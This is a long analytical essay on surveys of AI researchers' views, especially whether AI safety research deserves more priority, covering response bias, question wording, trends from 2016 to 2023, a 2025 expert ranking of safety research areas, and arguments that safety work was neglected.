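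The 2019 survey had only 21 respondents in China. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) report a much larger Chinese poll from May to July 2021, with 1,032 valid answers. They defined strong AI as a system that matches or surpasses humans in every aspect of intelligence. Sixty-eight percent of participants thought it would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77 percent thought people should develop it. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent must have held both views.

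Only about 300 of the participants were AI scholars or worked in AI research and development, and they were less likely than the others to see an existential risk. A group of 63 held honours from Chinese AI and computing organisations, and 72 percent of those who answered saw such a risk. Zeng and Sun shared the questionnaire openly on the messaging service WeChat, so the response rate is unknown and the results describe those who chose to take part rather than Chinese researchers in general.

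The 68 percent is also much less dramatic than it looks beside the conference surveys, because participants were asked whether strong AI posed an existential risk, not how large the risk was. Someone who put the risk at 2 percent could honestly have said yes. When participants described the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned losing control of the system. They also generally wanted research into the ethical problems of strong AI, but the poll did not measure how much.

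### Polls on surveillance and defence work

Two polls in 2020 asked about harms people could cause with existing AI. For one, the journal *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers in facial recognition, computer vision and AI, two thirds of them in Europe and North America. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* reports that more than 40 percent wanted a ban on real-time mass surveillance with facial recognition. More than half were uncomfortable with private companies or government agencies using the technology, but respondents were fairly relaxed about its use for airport identity checks and unlocking phones. These answers fit the high rating that the 2019 respondents gave to surveillance as an issue.

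CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals in US industry about projects funded by the Department of Defense. Thirty-eight percent felt positive about working on one, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. The most common reasons for refusing were discomfort with how the department would use the technology and concern about causing harm. Around 40 percent said stronger commitments to safety and privacy would make them more willing.

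In the 2019 survey, by contrast, 74 percent of respondents opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons. The two results are compatible, because a defence-funded project might involve disaster relief or basic research. CSET's respondents much preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones. CSET also polled only people in industry, while most of the 2019 respondents were academics. About half of CSET's respondents had worked for an employer with defence contracts.

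## Who answered, and how much wording mattered

Most people contacted for the two main surveys did not reply (1,282 of 1,634 in 2016 and 2,506 of 3,030 in 2019). The figures of 48 and 68 percent describe researchers who published at these conferences only if nonrespondents held roughly the same opinions as respondents. Nobody recorded the nonrespondents' opinions, but both teams used public sources to compare the careers of a random sample of them with those of the respondents.

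### How the nonrespondents differed

| | 2016, answered | 2016, did not | 2019, answered | 2019, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compared | 406 | 399 | 524 | 446 |
| Mean citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | | |
| Mean years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 | | |
| Mean h-index | | | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| PhD students | | | 33% | 20% |
| Work in academia | | | 80% | 68% |
| Men | 92% | 84% | 91% | 89% |
| First degree in Asia | 31% | 34% | 39% | 43% |

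In both survey years, the people who answered were less established than those who didn't. A few famous researchers pull up the average citation counts, but the gap is just as wide among more typical researchers. On the logarithmic scale that Grace and colleagues also report, a typical nonrespondent in 2016 had about 600 citations and a typical respondent about 365.

Grace and colleagues nevertheless call the differences small, and say they "can rule out large bias due to the demographic variables we measured". The gaps are modest compared with the spread within each group. The gap in years of experience is about 0.3 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap heavily. They also found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence, which suggests that a more senior sample would have given similar dates.

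In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers with a lower h-index and those working in academia were more likely to respond, even after controlling for the other characteristics. Overall, Zhang and colleagues saw no "evidence of concerning levels of response bias". They said their response rate was higher than in other surveys of AI researchers they had reviewed, but at 17 percent it was lower than the 21 percent in 2016.

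Neither team reports whether senior researchers answered the priority question differently from junior ones. The 2016 team compared seniority with forecasts. The 2019 team's regression on the priority answers included gender, workplace and geography but left out h-index and student status, which show two of the largest differences in the table. The shortage of industry researchers probably matters little, because on average they gave almost the same answers as academics.

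### Why similar backgrounds are not enough

Comparing the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents can reveal a bias in opinion only if background and opinion are correlated. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, half are interested in the future of AI and half are not, but both halves have the same mix of ages, citation counts and employers. In the interested half, 70 percent want more safety research and 30 percent answer surveys about AI. In the other half, 30 percent want more safety research and 10 percent answer the surveys.

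Suppose half of a field is interested in AI safety, and 50 percent of the whole field wants more safety research. A survey gets 200 responses, 150 from the interested half and 50 from the other half, and 120 respondents (60 percent) want more. A table comparing respondents with nonrespondents using their online profiles would show no difference, because the profiles don't record interest in AI safety.

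Some researchers refuse to answer surveys because of their opinions, as Hubert Dreyfus did with Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. In 2023 AI Impacts ran its survey for a third time, with mostly the same questions, and invited about 20,000 people. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited but declined. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

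Dietterich's refusal probably would not have inflated support for safety research, though. In the same article he called for funding to assess each risk and benefit carefully, and in 2015 he and Horvitz wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control. A person can dislike a survey about AI risk and still want more research on that risk, so even a strong link between opinion and refusal might have only a weak effect on answers to the priority question.

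Many others probably had no time. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored the 2023 invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking for more work. The 2019 survey offers indirect evidence too, since only 84 of the 352 people from the 2016 survey responded when Zhang and colleagues contacted them again. The other 268 had taken a very similar survey three years earlier, so most of them probably didn't refuse because they objected to such surveys in general, although some may have disliked the first one.

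### How far off the percentages could be

The share of the whole group that wanted more safety research depends on the response rate *r*, the share *s* among respondents and the unknown share *n* among everyone else:

true share = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *n*

In the 2016 survey, 21 percent of the researchers invited responded, and 48 percent of those respondents wanted more safety research. The share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from about 10 percent, if no nonrespondent wanted more, to about 89 percent, if all of them did. In the 2019 survey, 17 percent responded and 68 percent of them wanted more, so the range is about 12 to 95 percent.

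The range for 2019 could be wider still. Only 284 of the 524 respondents answered the priority question, and the reason is unclear. If the other 240 all quit the survey, the effective response rate was 9 percent and the range runs from 6 to 97 percent. In 2016 the software chose at random who would see the question, which adds chance error but no bias. Grace and colleagues, in their paper on the later surveys, report 167 answers for 2016, slightly fewer than the 176 an even split would have produced. With 167 answers, the margin of error is just under 8 percentage points.

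These extremes require every nonrespondent to agree, which is absurd. A more useful calculation is how different the nonrespondents would have to be to overturn a particular conclusion. For 2019, the obvious conclusion to test is that a majority wanted more safety research. Setting the true share to 50 percent gives

*n* = (0.50 − 0.17 × 0.68) / 0.83 ≈ 0.46

Support among nonrespondents would therefore have to be below about 46 percent, at least 22 points lower than among respondents. Equivalently, people who wanted more safety research would have to be more than 2.1 times as likely to answer as everyone else. The table shows what other ratios would imply.

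| How likely supporters were to answer, compared with others | True share in 2016 | True share in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 48% | 68% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 38% | 59% |
| 2 times as likely | 32% | 52% |
| 3 times as likely | 24% | 41% |

Known differences in response rates between groups suggest roughly which rows are realistic. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods (2025), Katja Grace reports that women answered the 2023 survey at about 66 percent of the overall rate, a ratio of about 1.5 between the overall rate and theirs, and people with first degrees in Asia at 84 percent. Opinions about AI could affect response more than gender does because they are closer to the subject, but an invitation that hides the subject should weaken their effect. The 2019 majority would therefore probably remain after correcting for uneven response, but only narrowly. The 2016 figure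 could easily be 10 points too high.

The conclusion that more researchers wanted AI safety research given higher priority than lower is harder to overturn. Among respondents, those wanting more outnumbered those wanting less by 36 percentage points in 2016 and 63 in 2019. To reverse the conclusion, those wanting less would have to be ahead by about 10 points in 2016 and 13 in 2019 among the people who didn't answer.

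People who work on AI safety are probably more willing than others to take part, as Grace acknowledges, but there are too few to affect the results much. In 2016, 8 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, removing them would only lower the share who wanted it from 48 percent to about 43 percent.

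Grace mainly defends the 2023 results by pointing out that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median probability, 5 percent, for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. This is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the 5 percent. It is weaker evidence about the priority question, because so many people choose round numbers that a median can stay at 5 percent even when the answers around it shift, whereas a share of respondents, such as 48 percent, would move with every change in who answered.

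The dispute continued in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 survey. One critic suspected that unconcerned researchers had not opened the questionnaire and would have answered differently. A defender replied that the critic had not estimated the size of this bias, and that it would interfere less with comparisons between questions. By that reasoning, if the 2019 survey's sample was somewhat too worried about AI in general, all the importance ratings would be too high, but their order could still be about right.

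Grace suggests a fairly direct way to measure the bias. The team could offer a random group of researchers much more than the usual $50, so that many more of them answer, and see whether their opinions differ from those of the normal sample.

### Whom the conferences miss

Even a perfect response rate would have left out everyone who doesn't publish at NeurIPS or ICML. Zhang and colleagues say their sample may underweight groups such as product-focused industry researchers. An engineer who fits a vision system into a car or runs a shopping site's recommendations has little reason to write a conference paper. In 2016, 82 percent of respondents worked in academia and 21 percent in industry, with some in both.

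Product staff see how AI systems fail in everyday use. This might make them keener on robustness research, or they might regard robustness as normal engineering that already gets enough attention. The surveys don't show which view is more common. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers in 2019, but this doesn't settle the question, because the industry researchers in the sample had also published research.

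The conferences also favour machine learning over other approaches to AI, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that they favour theory over applications. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts added four venues, including the AAAI conference and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which cover a wider range of AI. Grace and colleagues found that people from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. But machine learning had spread through most of AI by 2023, so the two groups' opinions may have differed more in 2016.

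Mitchell objected that even the larger survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, which cover fairness, accountability and similar subjects. Researchers who publish there might well want more research on the harms of AI but have little sympathy for work on existential risk. They would have had to combine both views in one answer to the 2016 priority question.

She also suspected that surveys like this mostly attract junior people, who get less email, and people who are eager to be heard. The comparison of careers supports her suspicion about junior people. Doctoral students are good respondents for a survey of what researchers think, but the sample is too young for a reader who wants the most experienced judgement in the field.

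### The invitation, the logo and the sponsors

The 2016 team left the survey's content and goals out of the invitation email, since researchers with strong views may be more likely to take part. AI Impacts still does something similar, and in 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". Grace reports that about 15 percent of the people who looked at the 2023 questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95 percent reached the last page, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. In the 2019 survey, 214 of the 524 respondents answered none of the forecasting questions, perhaps partly because of the technical error.

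A vague invitation does less to prevent selection bias when people recognise the sender. After Grace (2022) announced the results of the 2022 rerun on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that the survey had displayed MIRI's logo "fairly prominently" and asked whether this had affected who took part. A member of the 2022 team replied that they probably had no data on selection bias and that there was no obvious way to measure it. A member of the 2019 team suggested comparing the backgrounds of respondents and nonrespondents, but the 2022 team member answered that this could not isolate the effect of a logo.

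Three years later, in the FAQ, Grace described an informal comparison from 2022. She had sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, AI Impacts and none. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8 to 9 percent before reminders. The rates varied more between affiliations, but the variation looked like chance. She cautioned that this was "not a careful scientific experiment", because she had changed other parts of the email at the same time and sent some versions to very few people.

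Even a careful version of this comparison would not settle the dispute, because different groups of people can respond at similar rates. If a MIRI logo attracted 50 people who worry about AI and put off 50 who find MIRI ridiculous, the response rate would stay the same but the answers would change. To find out whether the logo changed the answers, AI Impacts would need to assign the logos at random and compare the answers under each one. The dispute has little bearing on the 48 percent from 2016, when MIRI's name appeared only on the last page of the questionnaire.

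Critics have also objected to the sponsors. Several of AI Impacts' funders, including Open Philanthropy, support effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher quoted by Scientific American, said some people in AI were uncomfortable with this focus on existential risk, which they believed came at the expense of other issues. The FTX Future Fund, another funder linked to the movement, encouraged the 2022 rerun, but AI Impacts says the money never came because FTX went bankrupt.

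Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. In the FAQ, she wrote that money for such work was easy to find, so the team had little reason to please anyone. She also wrote that much of the money went to respondents to reduce nonresponse bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then slant the results.

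This is a good reply to the charge that sponsors bought particular answers. The 2019 survey is another example, since the team published results showing low trust in the military even though the US Department of Defense helped fund the work. But sponsors can also influence surveys by choosing which researchers to fund, because those researchers decide which questions are worth asking. The two main surveys shared a sponsor and two authors, so their similar results are less convincing than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

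### How much wording changed the forecasts

The forecasts from 2016 show how much answers can depend on the question. The team asked one random group when machines would be able to do every task. It asked another group about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then about a job likely to be among the last to go, and finally about all occupations. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent expected an even chance of the first in 40 years and of the second, full automation of labour, in 90. (The published paper gives 100 years for the second.)

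Respondents expected full automation, when machines can do every job, to come 50 years after high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task. Jobs are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. When asked for the probability of each within 20 years, respondents gave median answers of 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all jobs.

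Grace and her co-authors don't know what caused the gap, which appeared again in the 2023 survey. In the preprint on that survey, they suggest that thinking through particular jobs may make automation seem harder. Some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. The question about tasks was also the only one that asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Because the questions differed in several ways, comparing them wasn't a clean test of wording.

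In a cleaner comparison, some respondents gave the year by which machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing, and their median was 40 years away. Others gave the probability that it would exist in 40 years, and their median was 30 percent, though consistent answers would have been about 50 percent. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that asking for years produced timelines 57 percent shorter than asking for probabilities. In 2023, the two versions gave 17 and 34 years, respectively.

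The format of a probability question may matter even more. A November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cited a result the institute had published in 2023. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When they gave it as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the risk of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

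Grace had already addressed this result in the FAQ. She knew of only one study with such an extreme effect, and argued that people who mean a tiny probability but feel they should enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. In the AI Impacts surveys, people who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher probabilities than others, which would be surprising if reflection made people realise they had meant a tiny probability. These arguments are reasonable, but a direct test would be better, and AI Impacts could easily give half of its next sample the "1 in X" version.

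Other critics thought the questions were loaded. Dietterich objected that, for some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, because the questions raised human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers believed in such a risk. She also concedes in the FAQ that the forecasts are unreliable and that it isn't clear which extremely bad outcomes people have in mind.

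### Whether the priority question is as sensitive

Respondents answered the priority question by choosing one of five labelled answers. They didn't have to give dates or probabilities, or assume that high-level machine intelligence will arrive. This format leaves less room for a thousandfold difference in answers, but small changes in wording can still move people from "about the same" to "more".

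AI Impacts tested one change in wording in 2023. Half of the people who got the priority question read the same four examples of safety research as in 2016, and the other half also read a fifth, about bias in AI systems. Grace and colleagues report that the extra example did not affect the results. Each half had about 665 of the 1,329 respondents, enough to detect a difference of roughly 5 percentage points but not a much smaller one.

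This is the best evidence that the result doesn't depend on every detail of the wording, but adding a fifth example is a small change. Bias was also a familiar topic by 2023, so many respondents may already have had it in mind. The test provides little evidence about the effect of larger changes, such as the new definition of safety research in 2019.

The 2016 survey had no "don't know" option. The 2019 survey did, and only 8 of 284 people chose it. Unless researchers were much less sure of their views in 2016, leaving the option out could have moved that year's result by only a few percentage points.

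The question mentions no trade-off, which could matter more. To find out, a team could ask a random half of its sample the usual question and the other half whether safety research should get more funding at the expense of other AI research. If support fell from 68 to 40 percent, for example, much of the original majority would have come from people who supported more safety research only if other AI research lost nothing.

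## Whether support grew: the test of later surveys

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their new definition of AI safety research might explain why support for giving it a higher priority was about 20 points higher in 2019 than in 2016. Checking this required surveying a new group of conference authors using the old definition, which AI Impacts did in 2022.

### The old question again

From 12 June to 3 August 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17 percent. These people were a random half of the authors, because the team shared the email addresses it had collected with another survey. AI Impacts considered much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own, so it returned to the 2016 wording for almost every question, including the question on priority and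 the definition of safety research used there.

The table compares their answers with those from the other years, including AI Impacts' next survey in 2023. The 2019 column leaves out the eight people who answered "I don't know", because the other surveys did not offer that answer. The average score counts "much less" as −2 and "much more" as 2.

| Answer | 2016 | 2019 (new definition) | 2022 | 2023 |
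|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 4% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 39% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 30% | 33% | 34% |
| Average score | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Number of answers | 167 | 276 | 263 | 1,329 |

AI Impacts reported that 69 percent of respondents wanted AI safety research to have more priority in 2022, up from 49 percent in 2016. The journal article on the later surveys gives 68 percent, the sum of the two rounded shares. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) wrote that "Support for AI safety research is up". The margin of error on the 20-point rise is about 9 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

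Between 2016 and 2022, the share answering "much more" rose from 14 to 33 percent, and the share answering "about the same" fell by almost as much. The share answering "more" was 35 percent in both years. These totals would look the same whether people moved straight from "about the same" to "much more" or many moved up by one step. The share who wanted less priority fell only slightly, from 13 to 11 percent.

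A change in who responds could also produce a rise like this. It would explain the whole rise only if people who wanted more safety research had become 2.3 times as likely to respond, relative to everyone else, as in 2016. That is a big shift, but MIRI's logo on the 2022 survey might have attracted sympathisers. The 2023 survey makes this explanation less plausible. Grace and colleagues report that that year's emails gave the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the University of Bonn as affiliations, and that 70 percent of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority.

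### What the new definition could explain

The 2022 respondents read the 2016 definition, so the new definition can't be the reason that 69 percent of them wanted AI safety research to have more priority. It could still have raised the 2019 figure of 70 percent. If it did, support under the 2016 definition would have been lower in 2019 and then risen to 69 percent by 2022. That rise would be only one point smaller than the effect of the new definition, so a large effect would imply that support also grew substantially over those three years.

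| Support in 2019 under the old wording (*x*) | Growth from 2016 to 2019 | Effect of the new wording | Growth from 2019 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| 60% | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| 70% | 21 | 0 | −1 |

The published results are consistent with all three rows and with anything between them. The new wording may even have lowered support, since it left out policy research, which some respondents might have wanted more of.

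A few facts hint at which row is closest. Conference norms were certainly changing after the 2019 survey. For its 2020 meeting, NeurIPS required authors to submit statements on the impact of their work for the first time, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds. This makes some growth after 2019 plausible. But support rose by only a point between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI. It would be a little surprising if the three quieter years before that had added 20 points. Support may have been close to its ceiling by 2022, however, so this is weak evidence against the first row.

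A team could easily measure the effect of the definition by giving a random half of one sample the 2016 wording and the other half the 2019 wording.

### New authors or changed minds

The rise from 49 to 69 percent doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the two surveys mostly reached different people. The 4,271 people contacted in 2022 were half of the authors, so the full pool was about 8,500, five times the 1,634 whom the 2016 team could contact. Even if everyone in the 2016 pool had still been publishing at these conferences, they would have made up less than a fifth of the 2022 pool. Their support could have stayed at 49 percent, and the overall figure would still have reached 69 percent if 74 percent of the newcomers wanted more safety research.

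Turnover was fast. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so about half had started in it after the 2016 survey. If newcomers were much more supportive of safety research than veterans, they would probably be more worried about AI too, and Grace and colleagues' figures support this only modestly. In 2023, 58 percent of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 percent, compared with 48 percent of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field and 55 percent of those who had started a PhD by 2003. These gaps are much smaller than the 25 points in the example above, but they concern a different question. The paper does not break down the priority answers by seniority.

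It would be better to ask the same people twice. Zhang and colleagues could match 49 of the 84 people who answered both the 2016 and 2019 surveys to their earlier forecasts. As a group, these 49 had moved their date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant. The date for the full samples moved only from 2058 to 2060, so a stable overall forecast can hide changes in individual forecasts.

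The team did not publish a similar comparison for safety research, and one would not have shown much. Fewer than half of the 2016 respondents answered the priority question, so probably only about 40 of the 84 could have been compared. Those 40 would also have read the new definition when they answered the second time.

In 2022, AI Impacts planned a better test of whether support had grown. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them questions they had answered before, so that it could compare "exactly the same samples of researchers over time". People from the 2016 survey would have read the same definition of safety research both times, which would distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who responded. AI Impacts describes this panel on its results page but gives no results from it.

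The 69 percent figure could have arisen because sceptics changed their minds, or because they ktheir views and became a smaller part of a growing field. A funder who wants to know whether the field would welcome more safety research can use the figure in either case. The difference matters more to someone who believes that the arguments for safety research won sceptics over.

### Russell's argument six years later

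AI Impacts also repeated the 2016 questions on Russell's argument about badly specified goals, with the same wording, so the answers are a second check on whether opinion had changed. The 2023 figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| View of the problem | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderately important | 70% | 82% | 86% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
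| Less valuable to work on today than other problems | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| More valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Easier than other problems | 26% | 14% | 13% |

Most researchers already thought the problem was important in 2016, so that share had limited room to grow. Their ratings of work on the problem changed more. In 2016, those who considered the work less valuable than other AI research outnumbered those who considered it more valuable by more than seven to one. By 2023, the two groups were about the same size.

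In 2022 many respondents still called the problem important but ranked work on it below other research. The 82 percent who called it important and the 40 percent who ranked the work lower add up to 122 percent, so at least 22 percent held both views, compared with at least 33 percent in 2016.

One explanation for the low value ratings in 2016 is that researchers thought advanced AI was too far away for the work to be useful yet. The later surveys fit this quite well. The combined forecast put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016, 37 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023, and the share who thought the work less valuable fell each time. But two trends moving together across three surveys are weak evidence, and many other things changed over those seven years. Researchers may also have become more interested because AI systems they used had started to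 do what people literally asked for rather than what they wanted.

Expectations of catastrophe, by contrast, rose little if at all. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in all three surveys, and the mean was 9 percent in 2016, 14 percent in 2022 and 9 percent in 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome did fall, from 20 to 10 percent. So a growing fear of extinction probably isn't the main reason support for safety research went up.

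### The latest figures

The 2023 survey is the largest of the series, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Among the 1,329 who answered the priority question, support was 70 percent, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Adding four new venues could have hidden a change among NeurIPS and ICML authors. Grace and colleagues' published comparison of venues can't rule this out because it covers forecasts but not the priority question.

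The share of respondents who want safety research to have more priority can stay at about 70 percent even as the amount they want grows, because they compare the priority they want with the current one, which changes. A researcher who wanted 100 people working on safety when there were 50, and later wanted 1,000 when there were 500, would answer "more" both times. Similarly, a fall in the share could mean that researchers had got what they asked for.

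Support for safety research did not amount to a wish to slow AI down. AI Impacts asked 675 of the 2023 respondents what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose a slower rate than the current one, 27 percent the current rate and 38 percent a faster one. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with the wrong goals came seventh when the paper ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. Many who wanted more safety research may therefore have been thinking of risks other than the one Russell described.

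Other surveys since 2021 mostly measured how worried researchers were. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues, 36 percent of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors, 72 percent were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17 percent were pessimistic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 people on their familiarity with safety research and on how different arguments shifted their views. The survey was open to anyone with graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience, so its respondents are not comparable with the conference authors.

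AI Impacts ran its survey for a fourth time in 2024, but Grace described the results as "coming soon" in the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025. The latest figure comparable with 2016 therefore appears to be the 70 percent from October 2023, now three years old. It is reasonable evidence that a large majority of researchers wanted more safety research then, but AI has advanced so much since that it is a poor guide to how strongly they feel today.

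### Which research experts favoured in 2025

A funder cannot learn from these surveys what kind of safety research to support, because each respondent gave a single answer for the whole field. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked specialists to rate them. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers on these areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

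Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

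| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
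| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The priority question combined opinions about importance and tractability, and the tractability question separates them. A conference author who thought interpretability research was vital but hopeless might have answered either "more" or "about the same". O'Brien and colleagues found eight areas that respondents considered highly important but not tractable on this budget. Some involved understanding how models work internally, and others involved security engineering, such as protecting model weights from theft. The team suggests these areas need larger programmes lasting several years.

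The exact ranking is fragile because most areas received only a handful of ratings. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its promise score would have dropped to 19.8 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues call the results "directional". The broader pattern is somewhat more reliable, since six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about better tests for dangerous abilities.

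Respondents also chose which areas to rate and were supposed to rate only those they knew. People tend to work on problems they consider important and solvable, so specialists may well have rated their own areas generously. All but one of the 53 gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both scales. The team left out policy research, one of the four examples in the 2016 definition, so the ranking can't show whether a funder would do better to spend the $10 million on that.

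## How the results were used to argue that safety was neglected

Supporters of AI safety research often argued that it was neglected, meaning that it had so few resources that extra money or people would do an unusual amount of good. Several cited the 2016 survey or its successors. But those surveys recorded opinions, and showing that the field was neglected also requires an estimate of how much work was already being done.

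### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Open Philanthropy, which helped fund both main surveys and is now called Coefficient Giving, compares problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours turned these criteria into a formula in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

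The three fractions on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Their product is the good that one extra person does, because the intermediate units cancel. Neglectedness depends only on the size of the existing effort, so one new person enlarges a group of 100 by 1 percent and a group of 10,000 by 0.01 percent.

People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals achieve less. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns usually diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. Suppose that share is 1 percent:

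| People already working on the problem | Extra people needed to double the effort | Share of the problem solved by doubling | Average share per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.0001% |

A newcomer to the smallest group achieves 100 times as much as a newcomer to the largest, although the problem is equally important and tractable in all three rows.

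However, 80,000 Hours warns that neglectedness is a useful guide only if other people are neglecting the problem for bad reasons. Few scientists work on preventing the physical causes of ageing, for instance, partly because many think it would be very hard. The forum post *Against neglectedness* adds that work on some problems yields most of its value near the end. If an AI system becomes safe only when researchers fix its last serious flaw, the first few percent of progress may prevent no harm, and the formula will overstate the value of early research.

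### How writers used the surveys

The argument that AI safety was neglected predates the survey results, which Grace and colleagues published in 2017. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced that Open Philanthropy would make the subject a major priority. Karnofsky described it as having "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability".

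In a 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin cited surveys of experts, but mainly to show that powerful AI might arrive within a few decades. To show that safety was neglected, he cited other figures: fewer than 100 people worked directly on the problem, and total spending that year was $9 million. He expected quick progress early on because "the easiest and most useful discoveries are still available".

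The profile scored AI risk 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability, 80,000 Hours' term for tractability. Every two points represent a factor of ten. According to 80,000 Hours' conversion table, the total of 27 points means one extra person would reduce existential risk by roughly 0.0003 percent. If 1,000 people had already been working on the problem instead of 100, neglectedness would have scored 6 and the estimate would have been a tenth as large. 80,000 Hours advises against putting weight on the absolute figures, but the tenfold difference shows how much the case depended on the headcount.

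AI Impacts relied more directly on the 2016 survey for its claim of "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. It cited the findings that nearly half of respondents wanted more safety research and that a third considered Russell's problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. Since 63 percent rated the work as less valuable, the second finding is a favourable way to describe the responses. If the conclusion of the safety arguments is that people should do more about the risk, "broad support" is generous for either result. The phrase fits the premises better, since 70 percent thought Russell had pointed at an important problem.

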